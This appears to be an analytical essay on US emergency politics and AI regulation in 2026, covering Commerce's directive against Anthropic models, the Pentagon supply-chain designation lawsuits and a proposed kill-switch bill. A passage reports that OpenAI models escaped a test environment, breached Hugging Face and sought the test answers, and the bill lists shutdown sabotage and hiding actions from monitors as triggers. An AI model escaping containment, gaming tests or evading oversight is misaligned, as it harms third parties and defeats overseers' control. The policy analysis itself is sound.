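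Lutnick ended the directive in two steps. On June 26, he exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos. On June 30, he withdrew the requirement for both models, after Anthropic improved the filter that blocks the reported technique and promised to cooperate with the government on security and future releases. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented Legion, notes that the precise terms remain undisclosed and that Commerce reserved the right to impose the requirement again. The letter contains no criteria for doing so and no promise of a hearing or appeal.

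The directive was extraordinary on any reasonable reading of the four questions. Its legal basis was doubtful, its reasons were secret, and a customer cut off on a Friday evening had no quick remedy. But it fits the Copenhagen School's sequence poorly, because no official first persuaded an audience that the nation's survival was at stake. Lutnick closed a service with hundreds of millions of users by sending a form of letter that his department already sent to chip companies. This more closely resembles the securitization through routine bureaucratic practice that Bigo and Huysmans describe.

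### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still had not released it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of left and right wanted it published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. On October 13, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to the text.

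Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress in August, argues that the government now decides which standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may use them. Two weeks after the Anthropic directive, OpenAI planned an open launch of its model GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On July 8, the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

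The criticism crosses party lines. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also described a de facto licensing system. It was written in June, before the framework was complete, and complained that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew how to get a license.

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cites two unnamed people who said that the government had begun deciding which companies could use the latest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The administration denies that any license exists, and a White House official told CNBC that it does not approve releases. The June order supports this denial, since it rules out using the framework as authority for mandatory licensing. Keeping part of the framework secret is reasonable, because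 published hacking tests could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass them. But these reasons do not apply to the rules on who is covered, how long a review may last or how a company can object.

Whether companies can really refuse is harder to establish. OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate and already limited access to its cybersecurity model, and one delayed launch does not prove that a system exists. But an official told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause its release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The request failed, and the directive followed. Other developers can reasonably infer that they may lose their product if they refuse, and they cannot test this without taking that risk.

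The framework is probably extraordinary in effect for the largest American developers. They are compelled by export powers that Lutnick reserved for future use, while the framework creates no formal refusal that a company could challenge. Conner imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but under a secret framework the party denied access might never find out. He also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

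### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments less alarming than its name. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that Trump signed an executive order the same day telling agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", without changing its legal definition. On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

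The case for the accord is speed, since a company can hire an auditor within weeks, whereas Congress may take years to require one. Voluntary commitments also avoid the burdensome regulation that the administration opposes. President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023 for similar reasons. The accord's weakness is enforcement, because a company that hires a lenient auditor, or none, breaks a promise without breaking the law. Critics of the June order would add that a bargain between the president and six large companies excludes everyone else.

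None of this makes the accord extraordinary. Companies promise to do what a legislature could easily require, and Congress can still replace the accord. It would become extraordinary if the administration used export controls against a company that missed a deadline, because the promises would then in effect be orders.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump announced on October 4. His office coordinates the spy agencies, so he has good access to evidence about foreign hackers and stolen models, which is a sound reason to involve him. But his office also works mostly in secret and has no general power to regulate American companies. Creating the task force broke no rule, and its known work so far concerns auditors and internal controls. The Paris School would still watch it closely, because officials who spend their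 careers looking for enemies may come to treat ordinary questions about AI as security questions, without anyone announcing a change of policy.

### The rule on remote access to chips

Chinese laboratories got around American limits on chip exports by renting computing power from data centers in other countries, so the chips never entered China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026) describes the Commerce Department's response, a rule that took effect on November 19. Companies now need a license for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

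The administration can fairly call this closing a loophole, because export limits make little sense if a laboratory in Beijing can use the same chips over the internet. The Chinese company Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

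Critics can reply that the department moved ahead of Congress again. The House had passed its bill on remote access because export controls had not traditionally covered such access. The department also issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before officials consider public comments. The exemption from ordinary judicial review that hampered Anthropic's customers applies here too.

Even so, the rule is much closer to normal politics than the June directive. It requires licenses for chips, which are physically shipped, so Commerce has a stronger legal basis than when it claimed that answering a question was an export. The rule is public and applies to all companies. Congress was also debating the subject openly, and in early December was considering still stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill. The administration thus used its most irregular procedure against an American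 company, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply-chain risk, and a more regular one against a foreign rival.

### Deregulation in the name of survival

Officials can also invoke national survival to avoid regulating AI. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Governments give up safety oversight because they fear a rival will otherwise win the AI race, and each government that does so gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

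Abiri argues that governments gain little from deregulating AI. A technological lead soon disappears, he says, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Rules need not slow innovation either, because clear ones reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. In his view, environmental standards for cars helped to create Tesla and BYD. Finally, he argues that deregulation damages the security it is supposed to protect. He expects it to give adversaries better tools for disinformation in the near term, to make biological weapons easier to build later on, and eventually to put uncontrollable AI into use.

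The argument about vanishing leads is weaker than it looks, because someone who expects AI to speed up AI research could answer that even a lead of a few months might decide the race. The car industry is also uncertain evidence, since subsidies for buyers also helped Tesla and BYD. Abiri is more persuasive on security, because a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen endangers Americans whether or not it is the world's best.

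In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting duty for the largest developers. The answer to all four questions is no, since a president may revoke a predecessor's order, Trump did it publicly, and Congress could have restored the duty by statute. The answers would also be no if Congress declined to pass a safety law because its members feared China. Both cases are difficult for securitization theory, since a claim about national danger may have settled the matter even though neither counts as extraordinary.

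The test does apply to some deregulation. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have blocked state laws on AI. That December, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. He argued that fifty different sets of rules would hold companies back in a race with America's adversaries. The order was public and states could defend their laws in court, but Trump was using executive action to pursue a goal that the Senate had just refused to write into law. This makes the order a borderline case, though a stronger example of an extraordinary measure than the revocation of Biden's order.

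Abiri's cases are better described as ordinary decisions influenced by a securitizing move. If the concept of an extraordinary measure included every rule that a government drops or never writes because of a security claim, it would cover far too much. Congress paid for the interstate highways partly on grounds of national defense, and nobody regards them as emergency politics. Securitizing moves can still damage democracy in these cases, because legislators who fear looking weak on China may stop debating whether a safety rule is worth its cost. But voters can reverse such a decision at the next election much more easily than they can reverse a secret directive.

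Avoiding rules can also make extraordinary measures more likely. When officials decided in June that Fable was dangerous, they had no statute that let them test it, hear the company's side and suspend it for a fixed period. The Just Security analysis of the directive warned that unless the government considers broader safety rules, Commerce may have only private, one-off orders to use.

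## Who decides whether a security claim is valid

Customers who lost access to Fable and Mythos in June had little chance of getting a judge to examine the government's reasons. Anthropic was better able to challenge an earlier security claim in court, the Pentagon's March 2026 designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. By the end of September, two federal courts had reviewed the designation and reached opposite results. Their disagreement concerns an old question in political theory about who may overrule an official who says that security requires setting ordinary rules aside.

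### Schmitt, Agamben and the audience

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party, wrote in *Political Theology* (1922), "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." By an exception he meant a danger so severe that the state must suspend its laws to survive. Legislators write laws for normal conditions, he argued, and cannot list in advance every emergency or the right response to it. Someone therefore has to decide whether an emergency exists and what to do about it, and no rule can dictate that decision. For Schmitt, whoever makes that decision holds supreme power, regardless of what the constitution provides in normal times.

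The need for a quick decision does not show that whoever makes it must also have the final say. South Africa's constitution lets courts rule on whether a declaration of emergency is valid, and the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed that legislators vote repeatedly on whether an emergency should continue. Schmitt could reply that such arrangements fail once a ruler with an army ignores them. But when the US Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no power to seize American steel mills during the Korean War, he returned the mills he had seized.

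In *State of Exception* (2003), the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben argues that the state of exception has become a permanent way of governing, as governments keep emergency powers long after the danger has passed and come to rely on them. Hitler's government suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire of February 1933 and never restored them, so Agamben regards the whole Nazi period as a twelve-year state of exception. He sees the same tendency in George W. Bush's 2001 order allowing the indefinite detention of foreigners suspected of terrorism.

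Agamben's thesis makes it hard to distinguish a dictatorship from a democracy whose judges can still restrict detention, as the Supreme Court did in several later cases about Guantánamo Bay. It also led him to wrongly dismiss Italy's first measures against COVID-19, in February 2020, as a response to an invented epidemic. The disease killed tens of thousands of Italians that year, and Italy ended its state of emergency in 2022. Emergency powers often outlast the reasons for them, but that has to be shown in each case.

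Critical Legal Thinking describes securitization theory as an "inverted and critical take" on Schmitt. Like Schmitt, the Copenhagen School holds that treating something as a matter of survival is a decision, and that whoever makes it claims freedom from the usual rules. Wæver's 1995 definition, which let elites decide what counts as a security problem, is especially close to Schmitt's view. But Wæver wanted fewer such decisions, whereas Schmitt thought they revealed the nature of politics. The later requirement that an audience accept the claim is another departure, because Schmitt's sovereign needs nobody's acceptance.

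A frightened public may believe a baseless warning, so an audience's acceptance does not make a claim valid. Judges are an unusual audience because they usually consider a measure after it has begun and have to explain in writing whether the law permits it and whether the government's reasons fit the evidence.

### The argument for deference

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in emergencies. They say governments often have to trade liberty against security, and the executive is best placed to judge the trade. It can act in hours, while a lawsuit may take months, and it can use intelligence without revealing it to an enemy. It also employs soldiers, spies and engineers, while most judges are generalists. They accept that presidents make mistakes in emergencies, but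 doubt that less informed judges would improve the results.

Critics answer that the need for speed is a reason to act before a judge has ruled, but not to prevent a ruling afterwards. Posner and Vermeule can respond that officials who expect to be overruled will hesitate. Hesitation is harmful during an attack, though it is useful when the evidence is weak.

Judges can read classified documents in private, and officials can use secrecy to hide mistakes. In 1953, the Supreme Court did not read a report on a fatal bomber crash before letting the Air Force withhold it. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about secret equipment.

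The premise about expertise assumes that experts made the decision and based it on what they knew. In 1944, the Supreme Court deferred to the army's judgment that Japanese Americans on the West Coast were dangerous, but government lawyers had not told the justices that naval intelligence contradicted the army. All three premises also assume that officials are trying to protect the country. If officials are using a security claim to punish a critic, a judge who defers completely will not find out.

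### The contract dispute

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin relied largely on undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it also signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

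That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

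Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind Biden's reporting duty, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

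The next afternoon, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", and added, "This decision is final." Even so, the Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months.

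The formal justification came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk memorandum on the next business day, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The designation rested on two laws, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. One is Section 3252 of the laws governing the armed forces, which Anthropic challenged before Lin. The other is Section 4713 of the laws on public contracts, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to fight two cases.

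### The California ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for speech that the First Amendment protects. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. Government lawyers said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without commenting publicly. But Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael had listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk in his memorandum. The two restrictions had been in force for two years, and Lin found no record of anyone at the Pentagon calling them a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public.

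Lin also held that the designation did not fit the statute. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. She read this as covering secret attacks, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had also skipped the power's safeguards. He did not tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence.

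One of the main concerns in the memorandum was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Michael repeated the concern in a sworn statement on March 17 but left it out of another a week later. Lin concluded that officials could have learned of their mistake by notifying Anthropic beforehand, as due process required. Giving notice a month earlier would have caused them little trouble, since they planned to keep using Claude for six months.

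The most sweeping order, Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic, failed with little argument because government lawyers conceded that no statute authorized it. Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics. But she rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

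The judge's account of the technology came mainly from Anthropic's executives. Because the government offered no evidence against it, she had to accept it, but no independent party had tested whether the Pentagon's checks would catch a subtle fault that a developer had planted.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit had refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The United States was then fighting Iran. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war.

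On September 25, the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorized by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). He also warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Reuters, 2026, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*).

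The majority read Section 4713 broadly. It took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, so neither word required a bad motive. In a passage CCIA quotes, the majority said the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." Under this reading, a company can be a supply-chain risk because it openly builds a restriction into its product.

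Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She warned that the majority's definition makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a limit that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Nearly every commercial AI model has been trained to refuse some requests, so under that definition a defense secretary could find grounds to exclude almost any developer they chose.

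### Why the two courts disagreed

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Actions under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's post and the designation | The designation |
| Main cause of the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of contract terms |
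| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. One uses the words "adversary" and "subvert", while the other uses "person" and "manipulate". An American company with a top-secret clearance is plainly a legal person but is hard to call an adversary, and "subvert" suggests secrecy and ill will more strongly than "manipulate" does. The two judgments about what the laws mean can therefore both be right.

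The courts also examined different actions. Lin reviewed a ban covering agencies with no role in defense and an order that government lawyers could not defend, both of which made the whole campaign look like punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion from Pentagon work, which is easier to connect with military needs. By June the government had also issued a decision on reconsidering the designation, and the D.C. Circuit combined a second petition with the first, so its judges may have had a later record.

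Both courts said they owed the executive deference, but they applied it differently. Lin held that even the greatest deference could not make up for the absence of any specific reason to expect sabotage. On motive, she considered evidence from outside the Pentagon's file, including an email Michael sent on March 4, the day after the designation, telling Anthropic they were "very close" to a deal. The D.C. Circuit called for "more deference" on national security assessments and treated balancing the risks of a new technology as the secretary's responsibility.

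None of this fully explains the conflict over the First Amendment, because the two courts drew opposite conclusions about the same officials' motives during the same week. The D.C. Circuit rejected the retaliation claim. The headline of Reason's report on the ruling, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), attributes the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms, not its speech.

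Michael's email fits that explanation better than Lin allowed. If the restrictions were the danger, a new contract without them would have removed it, and officials had good reason to keep negotiating. The threat to use the Defense Production Act also makes sense on this view, since limits on a product are more dangerous to a military that depends on it. But the government undermined this defense in California when it told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", which a new contract would not have prevented. That claim also makes the Defense Production Act threat hard to explain, because officials would have been forcing a suspected saboteur to supply the armed forces.

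The two statutes may have encouraged this inconsistency. Section 3252 required the government to make a case about covert sabotage, for which it had little evidence. The D.C. Circuit read Section 4713 more broadly, so that Anthropic's open refusal was enough.

### Speed, secrecy and expertise in the Anthropic case

The case gives little support to Posner and Vermeule's argument from speed. The Pentagon had negotiated for months, and it gave itself six more to remove a product it described as an unacceptable threat. Lin issued her first order 17 days after Anthropic sued, so the courts were not especially slow. The war with Iran does strengthen the case for the D.C. Circuit's April decision, because forcing a supplier on commanders during a conflict could do irreversible harm. But Lin's orders never required the military to use Claude.

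Secrecy played little part in the California case, because the government filed its entire record on the court's public docket, but it could matter much more in a future one. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, discusses a provision that bars courts from reviewing some actions when the government limits disclosure of its reasons. Its analysis describes several ways around the bar, one of which is that the provision may protect only the decision to withhold information. If judges read the provision more broadly, a future secretary could avoid a case like Lin's by limiting disclosure.

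Expertise is the most difficult of the three. The Pentagon knows far more than a judge about what happens when a system fails in combat, and the behavior of AI models is hard to predict. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Yet the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model. The department's loss of trust in Anthropic set the company apart. The reasons for it came from the same official whose negotiations had failed, and a judge can assess them without knowing how a neural network works.

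Posner and Vermeule could say that voters, not judges, should punish a secretary who abuses such a power. Voters can do so only if they learn of the abuse, and the facts that would let them judge Hegseth's decision came out mostly because Anthropic sued.

### What has happened since

Both rulings stood in early December. The Pentagon could remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defense work, but Lin's ruling still blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Huamani reports that Anthropic "respectfully disagrees" with the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and by mid-November the judges had not answered.

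Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians also supported a rehearing, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree. This prediction rests on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive.

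The California case may also continue. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal. An appeal against Lin's temporary order was already on hold pending the D.C. Circuit's decision.

### A security claim against a company

Hegseth wanted the military to have more AI, with fewer conditions. In his claim, the referent object was the nation and its armed forces, and the threat was a supplier that might withhold or weaken something they had come to rely on, rather than AI itself. A claim of this kind can succeed without persuading anyone that the technology endangers human survival. While the lawsuits continued, officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had started to deploy it.

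The government holds that elected leaders, acting within the law, should decide how the armed forces use their tools. Hegseth objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech executives". A commander cannot plan around a model that may refuse an order, and a supplier could add conditions once the military depends on it. The government's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. The concern about refusals has some basis, since a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, although Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

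Anthropic holds that a supplier may say what its product is unfit for, and that a customer who disagrees can buy elsewhere. Its limits on Claude's use existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor stop a forbidden use. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but he also argued that some uses of AI could undermine democratic values, which is a political judgment as well as a technical one. The government can fairly object that he was not elected to decide which lawful operations are compatible with democracy.

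Changing suppliers would have met that complaint. The designation went further, because it marked Anthropic as a danger to the country and showed other companies what could happen to them after a public quarrel with the government. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. The government can answer that other suppliers had not raised these objections to its "any lawful use" clause, which did apply to every AI contractor. But the punishment for refusing the clause was not a general rule, and officials announced it in posts about one company's ideology. Even at the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) criticized officials for making flimsy security allegations against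 businesses and attacking them on social media.

A security rule about a technology has to describe what is dangerous, so every developer can compare its product with the description and argue about it. When officials direct a security claim at a company instead, they can base it on distrust, which the company can do little to disprove. Congress could settle the underlying dispute itself by deciding whether the armed forces may let AI kill without human approval or analyze Americans' data in bulk. In this case, the answer depended on contract terms that an under secretary and a chief executive were negotiating by email.

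## What an AI crisis could do to democratic control

Trump, Hegseth and Lutnick did not declare an emergency over AI when they moved against Anthropic in 2026. A disaster caused by AI would give officials a better reason to act alone, and many more legal powers to do it with. People who distrust emergency politics fear that voters, legislators and judges would then lose control over AI and never regain it. Their argument depends on four premises:

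1. Somebody in authority will describe a serious AI incident as a threat to survival.
2. The audience will accept the description.
3. Acceptance will put power over AI in few hands.
4. The people who gain this power will keep it after the crisis.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises are true. If, for illustration, each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. In practice, the evidence is much better for some premises than for others. But even a one-in-four chance of losing democratic control over a powerful technology would be a good reason to prepare.

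### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how politicians react when an AI system causes harm by itself. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had entered its systems. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. They had escaped from a closed environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and gone looking for the answers to the test.

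The damage was limited. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the models reached some internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or its software. Alspach's *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident", while Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

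Journalists and politicians described the breach in dramatic language. Cameron's Scientific American article, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026), said the agent "ran amok". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argued in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026) that Congress should act before a disaster. But he presented the breach as a warning of something worse, and did not suggest that it had itself endangered the country. The White House said only that Trump's technology adviser was monitoring the situation (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner cited the breach in support of his existing proposal that the National Security Agency test powerful models before their release.

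In July, politicians mostly spoke of risk and asked for legislation. An incident that killed people would provoke stronger language, but deaths alone would not make it a security issue. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The US Congress responded two years later with a law that makes companies tell their neighbors which dangerous chemicals they store. The September 11 attacks in 2001 killed about 3,000 people and led to two wars and mass surveillance. One important difference is that only the attacks had an enemy behind them.

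An AI incident could look like an accident or an attack. A model that escapes from its developer's test resembles an industrial accident, but the same breach would resemble an attack if officials traced it to China. In the first days, officials may not know which it was. For five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, the public did not know whose models were responsible. If hospitals or power stations had failed during those days, politicians would have been under pressure to name a culprit before investigators had found one. Politicians are therefore likely to claim that survival is at stake after a deadly incident with a plausible foreign suspect, but much less certain to do so after an accident that a company admits to.

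### The shutdown bill

On July 23 Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down AI systems. They cited the Hugging Face breach, but their draft is dated July 13, before anyone outside the two companies is known to have heard of the breach. This fits Kingdon's model of policy change, in which a proposal often exists before the event that makes it attractive.

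The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power. They would have to keep the technical ability to shut the system down, and report any "covered incident" within 15 days. Outside structured testing, four kinds of event would count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
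- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary could determine that such an incident had occurred and order the company to respond in proportion to the danger. The order could range from suspending a single account to shutting the system down. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

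This would be an emergency power in the strict sense, since the secretary could use it only after finding that an emergency exists. It compares well with the letter Lutnick sent Anthropic in June because Congress would have granted the power openly, the secretary would have to report each order to Congress, and a company that received an order could challenge it before the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

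The terms still leave the secretary wide discretion. An order would have no expiry date, and the report to Congress would have no deadline. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. Three of the four triggers also require no harm. Read literally, they would let the secretary act if a system hid one harmless action from its monitor, and only the proportionality requirement would prevent a severe order.

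The power over individual accounts has attracted less attention than the power to shut systems down. The secretary could identify users who pose a risk of another incident, or merely of breaking the law or a company's terms of service, and order the company to cut them off. Only the company could petition against the order or seek review under the act. A newspaper or campaign that lost access would have to find another legal route, and the company might not want to challenge the government on its behalf.

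It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the breach that its sponsors cite. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill excludes structured testing and concerns systems offered to others. Lieu could answer that the bill defines red-teaming, its main example of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left. The breach also involved a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A court might have needed months to decide whether the bill applied, which is a serious fault in a law meant for emergencies.

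At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected chair of their caucus, wanted it passed before that Congress ended in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, supporters will have to introduce it again.

A separate Senate bill also stalled. On September 16, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought unanimous consent to advance a bill that would require an AI kill switch but let companies decide when to use it. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John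 Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had already reported that senators expected none of the pending AI bills to advance.

### Whether the audience would have to consent

After the July breach, the politicians who could have authorized emergency measures did not. Legislators disagreed about which model of regulation to adopt, and one senator blocked a bill by objecting. This is how normal politics works, though it may alarm someone who thinks the danger is urgent.

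Congress behaves differently after a catastrophe. Three days after the September 11 attacks, it authorized the president to use military force, with only one member of either chamber voting against. The Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers, became law within seven weeks of the attacks. What happened to the kill-switch bills in 2026 is therefore poor evidence of what legislators would accept after an AI system had killed hundreds of people.

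American law makes the audience's acceptance less necessary than securitization theory assumes. A president can declare a national emergency by signing a proclamation. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) describes how Trump did this in 2019 to pay for a wall on the Mexican border after Congress had repeatedly refused the money. Illegal crossings were near a 40-year low, and Trump said, "I didn't need to do this." Congress voted twice to end the emergency, and he vetoed both resolutions.

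Trump thus obtained an emergency power from an audience that had rejected his claim. Wæver's 1995 definition, under which elites decide what counts as a security problem, describes this case better than the later rule that an audience must accept the claim. It also strengthens the argument about AI by removing one premise. At an illustrative 70% for each premise, the chance that the remaining three all hold is about 34%.

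Public opinion would still matter. A president who acts without public support risks lawsuits and resistance from the states, and depends on officials and companies to carry out orders they may think unjustified. Public acceptance makes emergency rule easier and more durable, but American law does not require it at the start.

### American emergency statutes

In nine out of ten countries, the constitution provides for states of emergency, according to the Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Policymakers* (2022). These provisions specify who may declare one, when, and which powers follow. The US Constitution has no general emergency clause, although it lets the government suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention before a judge, during a rebellion or invasion. US presidents get most of their emergency powers from statutes.

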